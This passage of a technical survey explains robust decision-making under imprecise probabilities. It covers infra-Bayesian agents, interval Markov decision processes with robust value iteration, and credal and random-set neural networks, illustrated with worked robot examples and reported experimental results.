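A squeeze does not cause this problem. After a "firm" reading, the probability that the object is rigid lies between 0.79 and 0.95, so maximin still favours A, as planned. A maximin robot therefore does not always prefer to avoid free information, and the problem in this example arises because the reading reveals nothing about the object. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports an argument by Bradley and Steele that part of Good's result still holds for imprecise probabilities.

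### Keeping to the plan

One remedy is to choose a complete plan at the start and carry it out without choosing again. Decision theorists call this resolute choice. In the coin example, the robot uses A after heads because the plan requires it, and it keeps its 50% chance of success. It also has no reason to avoid reading the switch.

Kikuti and colleagues reject resolute choice mainly because of the computation it takes, since in general it requires comparing every possible plan. With three grasps and ten possible sensor readings, a robot would have to compare 3¹⁰ = 59,049 plans, whereas if it waits for the reading, it compares only three grasps. Kikuti and colleagues therefore use the consequentialist approach, in which a choice depends only on what can still happen, and accept that under some decision rules the robot will then miss better plans.

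Elga's argument about Sally is also an argument against resolute choice, because a past plan seems irrelevant to someone who cares only about money. This is persuasive for a person who is deciding now. But an engineer chooses the whole program before any coin lands and can judge it by its results across all the branches. Judged that way, the program that keeps to the plan is better. It needs an exception for surprises the plan did not allow for, such as an object that turns out to be made of glass.

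### Changing the update

Another remedy is to change how the robot updates, so that it still picks its original plan when it chooses again. The economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler, who had earlier derived maximin from axioms, described such a rule in 1993. Infra-Bayesianism, which Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel introduced in 2020 as part of AI alignment research, uses an equivalent rule formulated for learning agents.

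Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, explain how it works. In place of each probability distribution, the agent stores the distribution with two extra numbers, a scale λ and an offset b. It values an action as

λ × (expected payoff under the distribution) + b

and then takes the lowest result over the set, as in maximin. At the start, λ is 1 and b is 0. When the agent observes something, it makes two changes for each distribution:

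1. It multiplies λ by the probability that the distribution gave to the observation.
2. It adds to b the payoff expected from the branches that the observation has ruled out, weighted by their probability.

Ordinary updating discards those branches. Here their value stays in the calculation as the offset.

In the grasping example, the payoff is 1 for success and 0 for failure. The coin lands heads, so λ becomes 0.5. This rules out the tails branch, on which the robot would have used B. That branch contributes 0.5 × (1 − p), which is 0.35 if p is 0.3 and 0.15 if p is 0.7.

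| Grasp after heads | Value if p = 0.3 | Value if p = 0.7 | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.15 + 0.35 = 0.50 | 0.35 + 0.15 = 0.50 | 0.50 |
| B | 0.35 + 0.35 = 0.70 | 0.15 + 0.15 = 0.30 | 0.30 |
| C | 0.225 + 0.35 = 0.575 | 0.225 + 0.15 = 0.375 | 0.375 |

The robot now chooses A, as it had planned. The offset is smallest when p is 0.7, because the tails branch would have gone badly for a rigid object. That makes 0.7 the worst case for both B and C, and A does well there. The full rule then rescales the values so that a certain payoff of 0 is worth 0 and a certain payoff of 1 is worth 1. This changes the lowest values to 0.70, 0.30 and 0.45 without changing their order.

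If the set has only one member, the offset adds the same amount to every action and cannot affect the choice, so the method reduces to ordinary Bayesian updating.

In this example, the new rule and resolute choice lead to the same behaviour and share a weakness. The choice after heads depends on what the robot would have done after tails, which is the kind of dependence Elga objected to in Sally's case. The updated state also depends on the robot's task, so two robots with the same prior and evidence can store different offsets because one has to lift the object and the other has to sort it. Unlike infra-Bayesian states, Bayesian beliefs are independent of goals, so several programs can share them.

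### The 2026 experiments

Kosoy and Appel mainly wanted to address a different weakness of Bayesian learning. Its strongest guarantees assume that one of the agent's hypotheses is exactly true, which is implausible when the world is far more complicated than the agent. Aryal and colleagues built what they describe as the first proof-of-concept learning agent based on infra-Bayesianism, and compared its regret with that of Bayesian agents. Regret is how much more reward the best policy would have earned than the agent did.

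Most of Aryal and colleagues' tests used bandit problems, in which an agent repeatedly chooses between two options, called arms, and each arm gives a reward of 1 with some probability. As a check, they gave the infra-Bayesian agent a single distribution with the same hypotheses as a Bayesian agent. The two agents behaved identically in all four environments.

In another test, each arm's reward probability could change before every pull, within [0.3, 0.7] for arm 1 and [0.4, 0.8] for arm 2. The infra-Bayesian agent always pulled arm 2, which guarantees an average reward of at least 0.4 per pull. It could lose at most 0.7 − 0.4 = 0.3 per pull compared with the better arm, while an agent that always pulls arm 1 could lose 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5. Each Bayesian agent was certain of one of the four extreme combinations of the two probabilities. Only one of these, 0.7 for arm 1 and 0.4 for arm 2, favours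 arm 1. Aryal and colleagues acknowledge that a Bayesian with a uniform prior would also have chosen arm 2, so the test mainly shows how much a Bayesian agent depends on its prior.

They also tried a version of Newcomb's problem in which a predictor puts $10 in a closed box only if it expects the agent to leave alone an open box containing $1. The agent correctly took only the closed box when the predictor's accuracy was above 55%, and both boxes when it was below. It succeeded because its program allowed the prediction to depend on its policy. The agent knew all the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy, so this result has little to do with imprecise probability.

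The most informative test was a bandit problem with a trap. One arm gave a reward with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, and the agent had to learn which was which. In a "risky" world, the better arm also carried a small chance of a reward of −1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent assigned probabilities to which arm was better, but not to whether the world was risky. The Bayesian agents started with a probability of either 0.99 or 0.01 that the world was risky. "Greedy" agents always choose the arm that currently looks best, while Thompson sampling agents draw a hypothesis at random from their beliefs and act as if it were true.

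| Worlds that are risky | Agent | Prior for "risky" | Catastrophe rate | Median regret | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | none | 0.040 | 9.6 | 144.0 |
| 99% | Bayesian, greedy | 0.99 | 0.040 | 9.6 | 144.0 |
| 99% | Bayesian, Thompson | 0.99 | 0.075 | 28.8 | 124.8 |
| 99% | Bayesian, greedy | 0.01 | 0.650 | 609.6 | 960.0 |
| 99% | Bayesian, Thompson | 0.01 | 0.645 | 595.2 | 950.4 |
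| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | none | 0.000 | 39.6 | 40.0 |
| 1% | Bayesian, greedy | 0.01 | 0.015 | 0.4 | 4.8 |
| 1% | Bayesian, Thompson | 0.01 | 0.015 | 1.6 | 6.8 |

When most worlds were risky, the infra-Bayesian agent matched the greedy Bayesian agent with the right prior and did far better than the Bayesian agents with the wrong prior. When most worlds were safe, its median regret was about 100 times that of the greedy Bayesian. Each pull of the worse arm in a safe world adds 0.4 to the regret, so a regret of 39.6 means the agent pulled that arm 99 times. The figures imply runs of about 100 pulls, so the agent almost never tried the better arm and collected almost no evidence that it was safe.

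The wrong prior in this comparison was extreme, since it gave a probability of 1% to something that was true 99% of the time. The regret figures also imply that the trapped arm had about a 1% chance of catastrophe per pull, for an average loss of 10 per pull. A greedy Bayesian that knows which arm is better will avoid the trapped arm if 0.7 − 10r is less than 0.3, where r is its probability that the world is risky, so any r above 0.04 is enough. A Bayesian agent that started with r at 0.5 would probably have been as cautious as the infra-Bayesian one, but Aryal and colleagues did not report one.

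The experiments also did not include a maximin agent that updates every distribution by Bayes' rule, so they do not show whether the offset improved any result. The coin example suggests that the offset should help most when a plan covers several branches that hedge against each other.

The program handles only small sets of hypotheses and a finite number of outcomes, and its regret grows linearly with the number of pulls. It also applies only to problems where an action does not change the agent's situation, whereas a robot's failed grasp may knock the object off the table. Aryal and colleagues leave multi-step decisions to future work, although robust planners already use maximin in problems with changing states when the transition probabilities have known bounds.

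## Planning with interval transition probabilities

A robot that takes a series of actions has to judge each one partly by the situation it leads to. The standard model is the Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of a set of states, the actions available in each state, a reward for each action, and the probability of each next state given the current state and action. A policy assigns an action to every state, and the best policy has the highest expected total reward, usually with later rewards discounted slightly.

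An interval Markov decision process (MDP) specifies each transition probability only as a range. Givan, Leach and Dean described the model in 2000 as a "bounded-parameter" MDP. Interval MDPs are a special case of robust MDPs, which allow any set of transition probabilities. *Best-Effort Policies for Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Abate, Badings and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual goal as finding the policy with the highest expected return under the worst probabilities in the set. This applies the maximin rule to a whole policy.

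### Robust value iteration

Value iteration solves an ordinary MDP by calculating what each state is worth. The program starts with a value of 0 for every state and then updates all the values repeatedly:

V(s) = the largest value, over all actions a, of R(s, a) + γ × Σ P(s′ | s, a) × V(s′)

Here R is the reward, s′ is a possible next state, and γ is a discount factor slightly below 1. The values converge over repeated rounds, and the best action in each state is the one with the largest value.

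Robust value iteration changes only the sum. For each action, the program uses whichever distribution within the bounds makes the sum smallest. Suppose an action can lead to three states, currently worth 10, 4 and 0, whose probabilities lie in [0.5, 0.8], [0.1, 0.4] and [0.05, 0.2]. The program finds the worst case as follows:

1. Give each state its lower bound. These add up to 0.65, which leaves 0.35 to distribute.
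2. Raise the state worth 0 to its upper bound of 0.2. This uses 0.15.
3. Give the remaining 0.2 to the state worth 4, which brings it to 0.3.

In the worst case, the state worth 10 keeps a probability of 0.5, and the action is worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.3 × 4 = 6.2. Distributing the 0.35 to the best states first gives probabilities of 0.8, 0.15 and 0.05, which make the action worth 8.6 in the best case. With exact probabilities of 0.65, 0.25 and 0.10, the action would be worth 7.5. An ordinary planner using those exact probabilities would therefore prefer it to another action worth exactly 7, while a robust planner would choose the other action because 7 is more than the worst case of 6.2.

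Suppose a robot's attempts to move to the next point succeed with a probability between 0.6 and 0.9. The worst case is 0.6 in every round of the calculation, so the worst-case expected number of attempts rises from 1 to 1.4, 1.56 and 1.62 over the first four rounds, approaching 1/0.6, or about 1.67. If the success probability were exactly 0.75, the expected number would approach 1.33.

### Fixed and changing probabilities

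Suppose a robot taps a two-way switch twice, and each tap works with a probability between 0.4 and 0.6. The switch ends up in the opposite position only if exactly one tap works. As with the door on two mornings, the probability of that depends on whether the success probability is fixed or can change:

| Assumption about the success probability | Exactly one success |
|---|---|
| Unknown, but the same for both taps | [0.48, 0.50] |
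| May differ between taps, whatever the first result | [0.48, 0.52] |
| May also depend on the result of the first tap | [0.40, 0.60] |

Robust value iteration gives the last row. "Switch moved" and "switch not moved" are different states, and each has its own interval for the second tap. In the worst case, the second tap works with probability 0.6 if the first worked and 0.4 if it failed. Either way, the switch ends up in the opposite position from where it started with probability 0.4. Strong independence and epistemic irrelevance differed in much the same way in credal networks.

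A set of transition probabilities is rectangular if the values allowed in one state do not depend on the values in any other. The program can then find the worst case separately at each step. A weaker condition lets the uncertain probabilities for different actions in the same state depend on each other. The best policy may then require choosing actions at random, as with the hidden coin toss between two grasps.

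Rectangularity also stops a maximin robot from abandoning its plan. If the robot sees the coin before it grasps, heads and tails become separate states with separate worst cases. The robot therefore plans from the start to use the loose scoop, which has a 45% chance of success, and never considers the plan with a 50% chance.

Planning is harder when the success probability has the same fixed value in every state. For the switch, a high probability is bad after a successful first tap and good after a failed one, so the program must consider the states together to find the worst case. Abate and colleagues cite a proof by Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem that planning with general sets of transition probabilities is NP-hard, even if the sets are convex. The best plan may also depend on the robot's history, because each success is evidence that the fixed probability is high.

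Keeping the probabilities fixed causes no such difficulty if they are fixed only across repeated visits to the same state. Riccardi, Badings and colleagues (2026) note in *Temporal Logic Control of Nonlinear Stochastic Systems with Online Performance Optimization* that the best guaranteed result in an interval MDP is the same whether or not the probabilities can change between visits. The harm comes from ignoring links between the probabilities at different states.

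### Intervals from data

Suppose a robot has tried a move 100 times and succeeded 80 times. The Clopper–Pearson method, a standard way to calculate a confidence interval for a proportion, gives [0.71, 0.87] at 95% confidence. But a guarantee for the whole plan requires every interval in the model to contain its true probability. With 1,000 unknown probabilities, engineers usually divide the permitted 5% error equally among them, so each interval needs 99.995% confidence. At that level, the interval for the same move widens to about [0.60, 0.93], and the interval for an action the robot has never tried is [0, 1].

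Schnitzer, Abate and Parker (2025) prove in *Efficient Solution and Learning of Robust Factored MDPs* that, with the chosen confidence, the policy's expected performance on the real system is at least as good as the value the program calculated. The guarantee applies to the average over many runs, so a guaranteed success probability of 0.73 still allows 27 failures in 100. It also assumes that the robot always knows which state it is in and that the system still behaves as it did when the engineers collected the data, so it no longer applies if somebody has since waxed the floor.

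Dividing the error among so many probabilities widens each interval. A factored model reduces the number of probabilities by describing independent parts of the system separately. Two robots with 100 possible positions each have 10,000 joint positions, but if they move independently, the program can learn each robot's movements separately.

The planner then has to multiply the parts' probabilities, which can make the bounds too loose. Suppose two independent components work with probabilities p in [0.2, 0.6] and q in [0.1, 0.3], and the robot earns 1 if both work or both fail. The lowest expected reward is 0.42, when p is 0.6 and q is 0.1. Interval arithmetic calculates bounds for each of the four joint outcomes and requires only that the four probabilities add up to 1. This gives a lower bound of 0.30, because it allows combinations of probabilities that no values of p and q could produce.

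Schnitzer and colleagues tighten the bounds with inequalities that Garth McCormick published in 1976, which preserve part of the relationship between a product and its factors. For example, (p − 0.2)(q − 0.1) cannot be negative, so pq must be at least 0.1p + 0.2q − 0.02. With all of McCormick's inequalities, the program recovers the exact 0.42.

In seven test problems, this method matched the exact results to the precision reported, while interval arithmetic was off by 8% to 36%. For an aircraft collision-avoidance problem, the exact method took 2,536 seconds to guarantee a value of 0.73. McCormick's inequalities gave the same figure in 44 seconds, and interval arithmetic gave 0.65 in 6 seconds.

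Tighter bounds also reduce the data needed. On the aircraft problem, a model without factors needed a million simulated trajectories to reach a certain guarantee. For the same guarantee, a factored model needed about 100,000 with interval arithmetic and about 60,000 with McCormick's inequalities, so most of the saving came from the factored structure.

### Links between states

Transition probabilities in different states can also depend on the same unknown quantity. *Robust Parameter Learning for Uncertain MDPs* (Schnitzer, Abate and Parker, 2026) gives the example of a Mars rover that receives commands over two unreliable satellite channels. At each position, the probability that a command arrives is a weighted average of the two channels' reliabilities, where the weights are known but the reliabilities are not. Using a separate interval for each position ignores this dependence.

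Before planning, the method narrows the probability intervals by using the relationships between them. Suppose one position uses only channel 1, and trials give an interval of [0.7, 0.9] for its success rate. Another position uses the average of both channels, with a rate in [0.80, 0.85]. Channel 2 must then have a reliability of at least 2 × 0.80 − 0.9 = 0.7, so a position that uses only channel 2 gets the interval [0.7, 1], even if the rover has never been there. The method repeats this calculation for every distinct probability formula in the model, using linear programming, and then runs ordinary robust value iteration on the narrower intervals.

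On a rover problem with about 192,000 states, separate intervals from 100,000 trajectories bounded the optimal policy's success probability only between 0 and 0.797. The linked intervals narrowed this range to between 0.488 and 0.515, while the total calculation time rose from 92 to 115 seconds. A tighter method, which keeps the links between probabilities within each state, did not finish in two hours. A less computationally demanding method, which bounds each hidden quantity separately, sometimes made the bounds worse. In another problem, it widened the bounds on an expected reward from [38.4, 49.3] to [16.6, 5,422].

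Sometimes no values of the hidden quantities fit all the intervals, a conflict that would go unnoticed if each interval were used separately. If the assumed formulas are correct, the probability of such a conflict is at most 0.1% at the confidence level in these tests, so a conflict is strong evidence that the formulas are wrong.

### From a moving robot to a grid

A robot's position and speed vary continuously, but value iteration needs a finite list of states. An interval abstraction divides the continuous range into cells and treats each cell as one state. Because the robot could be anywhere in its cell, the probability of moving to another cell is given as an interval, even if the engineers know the noise distribution exactly.

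For example, a robot in a corridor divided into 1-metre cells tries to move forward exactly 1 metre, with a Gaussian error whose standard deviation is 0.5 metres. If it starts in the middle of its cell, it lands in the next cell with probability 0.68. If it starts at either edge, the probability is 0.48. The transition probability therefore lies in the interval [0.48, 0.68]. Smaller cells would narrow the interval but increase the number of states.

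Riccardi and colleagues prove that the real robot's probability of completing its task lies between the interval model's worst-case and best-case probabilities. Their proof assumes that the model of the robot's motion is known and that the noise is independent from step to step, so it does not cover an unmodelled slippery patch.

Each action can also stand for a small range of motor commands. The guarantee is calculated for the whole range, and a second program chooses a command while the robot is moving, minimizing a combined measure of control effort and distance from the goal. In simulations of a car that has to build up speed to climb a hill, this reduced the average of that measure by 53%, while the guaranteed success probability fell only from 0.991 to 0.987. For a steered car, a moderate range of commands reduced the measure by about 2%, but a slightly larger range lowered the guarantee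 from 0.992 to 0.121. On a laptop, the second program took 4 to 7 seconds per step for the two cars, which is too slow for many robots.

Huynh, Parker and Feng (2025), in *Optimization-Based Robust Permissive Synthesis for Interval MDPs*, preserve flexibility by keeping as many actions as possible in each state while still guaranteeing the task. In their example, a fast route reaches the goal with a probability between 0.68 and 0.88, and a medium-speed route takes two steps. If the task requires a guaranteed success probability of 0.65, their method keeps only the fast route. If it requires 0.60, the method keeps both.

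### Navigation and hopping robots

In early work combining these abstractions with learning, *Safe Learning for Uncertainty-Aware Planning via Interval MDP Abstraction* (Jiang, Zhao and Coogan, 2022) simulated a mobile robot on a grid of 25 cells, where an unknown slope pushed it off course. The program bounded the slope's effect using a Gaussian process, a statistical method that estimates an unknown function and the likely error at each point. It then converted these bounds into transition intervals and let the robot explore only with actions that could not lead to a hazard under the current bounds.

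After an average of 15 rounds of 250 steps, the program found a policy with a worst-case probability of 1 of reaching the goal safely. This was possible because the random noise never exceeded 0.2 of a cell's width. A robot aiming for the centre of a cell can be off by up to 0.5 of a width, so it could not miss the cell once the remaining uncertainty about the slope fell below 0.3. The result also depends on the slope bounds, which Jiang and colleagues set at two standard deviations.

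In *A Unified Approach to Multi-task Legged Navigation* (Jiang, Coogan and Zhao, 2024), the same group planned for a one-legged hopping robot in a simulated area 15 metres square. Each action was a hop of one or two cells in one of four directions. A neural network predicted where the robot would land for a given leg angle, and an optimiser searched for the angle that would land it closest to the target cell. The robot had to have a worst-case probability of at least 0.65 of reaching a goal without touching hazards, and it could collect optional rewards on the way. When the planner gave these rewards more priority, the average total rose from 61 to 136 in one set of runs. All the experiments were in simulation, and Jiang and colleagues named Digit, their two-legged robot, as the next step.

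### Ties among worst-case plans

A drone's flight plan does not affect the wind, so planning as if the wind were always as unfavorable as possible can be too cautious. Abate and colleagues use this example to motivate a partial remedy, a way to choose between plans whose worst cases are equally good.

Suppose one action is worth between 6.2 and 8.6 and another is worth exactly 6.2. Robust value iteration treats them as equal, although the first is never worse and is usually better. A best-effort policy avoids such mistakes because, by definition, no other policy does at least as well under all the allowed probabilities and better under some. Abate and colleagues prove that there is always a worst-case optimal policy that is also best-effort. To find one, their program takes all the worst-case optimal policies and keeps those with the highest best case. If a tie remains, it compares how quickly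 their values change as the probabilities move away from the worst case or the best case.

The tests used grids on which a robot could slip and stay where it was. For each direction, the robot had two actions. One had a fixed probability of slipping, and the other's could be the same or lower. PRISM, a widely used planning and verification program, tended to choose whichever action came first in the model file. It chose the better action in 85% to 90% of states when that action came first, but in only 21% to 23% when it came second. The best-effort method chose the better action in every state, and its extra step less than doubled the running time.

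This breaks only exact ties. If the second action were worth exactly 6.3, the best-effort policy would have to choose it over the one worth 6.2 to 8.6. Abate and colleagues leave near-ties and the use of a Bayesian prior over the set to future work.

### Comparison with a Bayesian plan

A Bayesian planner averages over the unknown probabilities. Suppose a shortcut takes 10 seconds, or 60 if the robot slips, and the main corridor always takes 25. The robot has slipped on 2 of 20 trips through the shortcut. With a uniform prior, the probability of slipping on the next trip is 3/22, or 0.14, so the shortcut takes 16.8 seconds on average and the Bayesian planner uses it. The 95% Clopper–Pearson interval for the probability of slipping is [0.01, 0.32]. At the upper end, the shortcut takes 25.8 seconds on average, so a robust planner uses the corridor.

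By the Bayesian estimate, the robust planner adds about 8 seconds to each trip to avoid a possible loss of less than 1 second. The posterior probability that the corridor is faster is only about 3%. A robot using this planner also stops collecting evidence about the shortcut, so the shortcut's interval never narrows. The infra-Bayesian agent avoided the better arm for the same reason.

The robust planner becomes more cautious as the number of uncertain places grows. If a route crosses ten patches of floor with the same record as the shortcut, the planner allows for 3.2 slips per trip. A Bayesian who treats the patches' slip rates as independent expects 1.4, and is more than 99% sure that the long-run average is below 2 slips per trip. The robust planner assumes that all ten rates are at their upper limits together, much as interval localisation allows for every error being in the same direction.

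Robust planning is more useful when failures are rare and serious. If the robot has never slipped in 20 trips, a uniform prior gives a slip probability of 0.045 for the next trip, while the Jeffreys prior, another common choice, gives 0.024. The robot could therefore appear to meet a 3% safety limit under the Jeffreys prior but not under the uniform prior. The 95% interval, which does not depend on a prior, extends to 0.17, so 20 trips are too few to establish that the robot meets the limit.

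Neither method protects the robot if conditions change. If all 20 trips were on a dry floor, the posterior and the interval both describe how the robot moves on a dry floor. Engineers who expect rain have to use their judgement to widen the interval or include wet floors in the prior.

Bayesian planning can also require a lot of computation. Each trip changes the posterior, so an exact planner has to include the possible records of future slips in its states. Planning with the current average avoids this computation but ignores the value of learning. A practical compromise is to choose the plan with the best average among those whose worst case is acceptable. If any average time up to 30 seconds is acceptable, the robot can use the shortcut, because its worst-case average is 25.8 seconds.

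### When the robot cannot see its state

In a partially observable MDP (POMDP), sensor readings reveal the state imperfectly, so the robot has to choose actions using its memory of past readings. Finding the best policy is hard even with exact probabilities. *Robustness Analysis of POMDP Policies to Observation Perturbations* (Kraske, Ho and colleagues, 2026) therefore starts with a finished policy and calculates how far the sensor's error rates can drift before the policy's performance falls below a chosen limit.

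Worst-case performance never improves as the permitted drift grows, so the program can find the largest drift the policy tolerates by repeatedly halving the range. If the policy tolerates a drift of 0.1 but not 0.2, the program tries 0.15 next. The method works for policies with finite memory, and Kraske and colleagues report that it can handle problems with tens of thousands of states.

It matters here whether the errors are fixed or can change between visits to the same state. A sensor with a constant fault has the same error rates on every visit, whereas changing errors can have different rates depending on what the robot remembers. Assuming that errors can change is more cautious, and the time needed to check a policy under this assumption grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. For fixed errors, it can grow exponentially. A policy that tolerates changing errors of a given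 size also tolerates fixed errors of that size, so engineers can run the faster check first.

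## Neural networks that predict sets

Planners need error rates for a robot's sensors, but on many robots a neural network recognises objects. Its last layer gives each class a score, called a logit, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities that add up to 1.

Suppose a network looks at a camera image and gives "cup" and "mug" a probability of 0.5 each. The doubt may come from noise, because people labelled similar objects as cups half the time and as mugs the other half, or from a lack of data, because the object is unlike anything in the training images. As with a map cell at 0.5, the number does not show which. *Set-based v.s. Distribution-based Representations of Epistemic Uncertainty* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) explains that a single predicted distribution assumes the relation between images and classes is known precisely, so it can express only doubt from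 noise.

An ordinary network may also be highly confident in a wrong prediction. In *Random-Set Neural Networks*, Manchingal, Mubashar and colleagues (2023) altered images of handwritten digits to mislead a standard network, which predicted wrong digits with 99% and 97% confidence. Their network, which predicts belief functions, had confidences of 33% and 48%.

Researchers have several ways to make a network output more than one distribution:

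| Method | What goes in | What comes out | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credal set from an ensemble | Ordinary labels | An interval for each class | The same as an ordinary ensemble, often 5 or 10 networks |
| Interval weights | Ordinary labels | An interval for each class | Two numbers for each weight |
| Decalibration | One trained network and its training data | An interval for each class | A short calculation after training |
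| Random-set network | Ordinary labels | A belief function over sets of classes | One network with a larger output layer |
| Two-headed credal classifier | Labels that are sets of distributions | All mixtures of two distributions | One network with a second output layer |

### Credal sets from ensembles and interval weights

An ensemble is a group of networks trained separately, usually from different random starting points. If two networks both give "cup" a probability of 0.5, the interval is [0.5, 0.5], which indicates noise. If one gives 0.1 and the other 0.9, the average is still 0.5 but the interval is [0.1, 0.9], which indicates a lack of data.

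With three classes, suppose three networks give "cup", "mug" and "bottle" these probabilities:

- 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1
- 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3
- 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1

The lowest and highest values give the intervals [0.3, 0.6], [0.2, 0.6] and [0.1, 0.3]. These intervals also allow the distribution (0.3, 0.4, 0.3), which is not a mixture of the three predictions, so the credal set is larger than needed to represent the networks' disagreement.

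A single network can predict a set if its weights are intervals. If a weight lies in [0.4, 0.6] and its input is 2, the product lies in [0.8, 1.2], and the network carries such ranges through to its output. CreINN, one of the models in Manchingal's *Epistemic Deep Learning* (2025), works this way. Interval arithmetic tends to widen the ranges at every step, so training has to keep them from growing through the layers.

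A Bayesian can use the same ensemble by treating its members as equally probable. Wang and colleagues compared the two interpretations on identical predictions from six kinds of model, using three uncertainty measures for each interpretation. They tested selective prediction, in which a program declines to classify the inputs it is least certain about, and a good uncertainty measure makes the remaining answers more accurate. They also tested the detection of unfamiliar inputs, scored as the probability that a random unfamiliar input gets a higher uncertainty value than a random familiar one, so guessing scores 0.5.

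For networks trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, the best credal measure and the best Bayesian measure both scored 0.982 on selective prediction. When the unfamiliar inputs were photographs of house numbers, the best credal measure scored 0.830 and the best Bayesian measure scored 0.817. The worst credal measure scored 0.780, so the choice of measure mattered more than the choice between a set and a distribution.

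Other methods also train the networks differently, so their gains do not show that the credal set itself helped. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026), a review, reports that credal deep ensembles detect unfamiliar inputs better than standard ensembles at similar accuracy. *Learning Credal Ensembles via Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) reports that its own method, CreDRO, consistently outperforms standard ensembles.

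### Intervals from one trained network

*Efficient Credal Prediction through Decalibration* (Hofman, Löhr and colleagues, 2026) computes a probability interval for each class from one trained network instead of several. The program adds the same number to one class's logit for every training image, and increases that number until the training labels become too improbable, for example less than 80% as probable as under the original network. It then decreases the number until the same happens. Adding each of these two limits to the class's logit for a new image gives the two ends of the class's interval.

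Suppose the limits for "cup" are −0.5 and 0.5, and the network gives a new object a 0.7 probability of being a cup. The odds of 2.33 can fall to 1.42 or rise to 3.85, so the probability interval is [0.59, 0.79].

Hofman and colleagues judged the intervals by coverage and efficiency. Coverage is the share of images for which the credal set contains the true distribution, and efficiency is 1 minus the average interval width. For the true distribution, they used the labels that about 50 people had given each image in the CIFAR-10 test set. At high coverage, their method gave better combinations of coverage and efficiency than CreRL, an ensemble method based on the same idea of plausibility. The ensemble methods were slightly better at detecting unfamiliar inputs but needed up to ten times as many networks. Decalibration also works with large pretrained models such as CLIP, which matches images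 to text and is too expensive for most users to retrain.

In the method's formula, the limits on the shifts depend on the training data and are the same for every new image, so two images with the same predicted probabilities always get the same intervals. The method therefore does not solve the original problem of distinguishing the ambiguous mug from the unfamiliar object, since both have predicted probabilities of 0.5. The intervals are still useful because they show how firmly the training data as a whole fix the network's outputs.

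### Belief functions over sets of classes

A random-set network outputs belief values for sets of classes as well as for single classes. Suppose it gives 0.5 to "cup", 0 to "mug", 0.1 to "bottle" and 0.9 to the set {cup, mug}. The mass on that set is its belief value minus those of its members, 0.9 − 0.5 − 0 = 0.4. "Cup" therefore has the interval [0.5, 0.9] and a pignistic probability of 0.7.

Ten classes can form 1,013 sets of two or more members, and a hundred classes can form about 10³⁰. Manchingal and colleagues therefore keep only a few sets, chosen because their classes overlap in the features of the training images. They report that their method is more accurate and detects unfamiliar inputs better than Bayesian networks and ensembles on several image collections.

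The training target for each set is 1 if the set contains the true class and 0 otherwise, so it is unclear why the intervals should widen on unfamiliar inputs. If people label half of some objects as cups and half as mugs, the best outputs under the usual loss are 0.5 for each class and 1 for the pair, which leaves no mass on the pair. That is correct if the labels differ only because of noise. But training never rewards the network for putting mass on a pair, so on unfamiliar images a pair gets mass only if its output happens to exceed the sum of the outputs for its two classes.

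Woodley, Tolloso and colleagues tested such a network on recorded driving data in *Random-Set Graph Neural Networks* (2026). The network classified road users from features such as their position, using links between consecutive video frames. In the first two tests below, the unfamiliar inputs were road users from two classes left out of training. In the third, they came from a different dataset. The table gives scores for detecting these inputs, based on either the entropy of the predicted probabilities or the width of the interval.

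| Test | Ordinary network, entropy | Random-set network, entropy | Random-set network, width |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROAD, two classes left out | 0.425 | 0.662 | 0.342 |
| nuScenes, two classes left out | 0.463 | 0.500 | 0.521 |
| Trained on ROAD, tested on nuScenes | 0.001 | 0.053 | 0.083 |

On ROAD, the random-set network was about as accurate as the ordinary one (74.6% against 75.4%) and detected the missing classes better, but only when uncertainty was measured by entropy. On average, its intervals were narrower for unfamiliar road users than for familiar ones. In the last test, both networks were more certain about almost every unfamiliar object than about familiar ones. Woodley and colleagues call the random-set result partial robustness, but its score of 0.083 is far worse than guessing.

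The nuScenes run probably went wrong. The random-set network's log loss of 2.079 and Brier score of 0.875 are exactly what it would get by giving each of the eight classes a probability of 1/8. The reported average interval width was about 2.06, although a probability interval cannot be wider than 1.

In a separate test on two standard datasets, a version without multi-class sets had the highest average detection score, though its results varied more. The benefit may therefore not come from the sets. No vehicle acted on the network's outputs in any of these tests. Manchingal's thesis also describes deploying a random-set network to classify the weather for autonomous racing.

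### Training on imprecise labels

The imprecision can also come from the labels. Suppose ten people label an object, and seven say "cup", two say "mug" and one says "bowl". Engineers usually train on the majority answer or on the distribution (0.7, 0.2, 0.1). *Epistemic Learning from Imprecise Annotation* (Wang and Chau, 2026) instead uses the set of all distributions that give "cup" a probability of at least 0.7.

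Their network has two output layers, or heads. The pessimistic head is trained on the least favourable distribution in the label set, which puts the free 0.3 on the class to which the head assigns the lowest probability. The optimistic head is trained on the most favourable distribution, which puts the 0.3 on the class to which the head assigns the highest probability. The final prediction is the average of the two heads' outputs, and the distance between those outputs measures the uncertainty.

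For the ten labels above, a perfectly fitted pessimistic head gives (0.7, 0.15, 0.15) and an optimistic one gives (1, 0, 0). The distance between them is 0.3, which is the share of people who disagreed with the majority. Many researchers would call such disagreement noise. Both heads also give "mug" and "bowl" equal probability, although "mug" received two votes and "bowl" received one.

Wang and Chau compared their network with an ensemble of five networks. Calibration error is the average gap between a network's confidence and its accuracy. The last column shows accuracy in selective prediction, averaged over all rejection rates.

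| Images and source of labels | Accuracy (%): two heads, ensemble | Calibration error (%): two heads, ensemble | Selective prediction (%): two heads, ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, human annotators | 87.0, 87.0 | 2.9, 4.3 | 97.1, 96.9 |
| CIFAR-100, another network's softened predictions | 77.2, 72.7 | 10.6, 29.9 | 90.6, 86.5 |
| CIFAR-100, exact labels softened by 5% | 79.3, 80.3 | 2.7, 9.1 | 93.4, 93.8 |

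Matching five networks with one is a good result, but the large gain in the second row may have a simpler cause than the use of sets. The ensemble learned directly from softened labels, which teach a network to be less confident than it should be, while the optimistic head sharpens those labels again. Comparing the method with an ensemble trained on equally sharpened labels would separate this effect from that of the sets.

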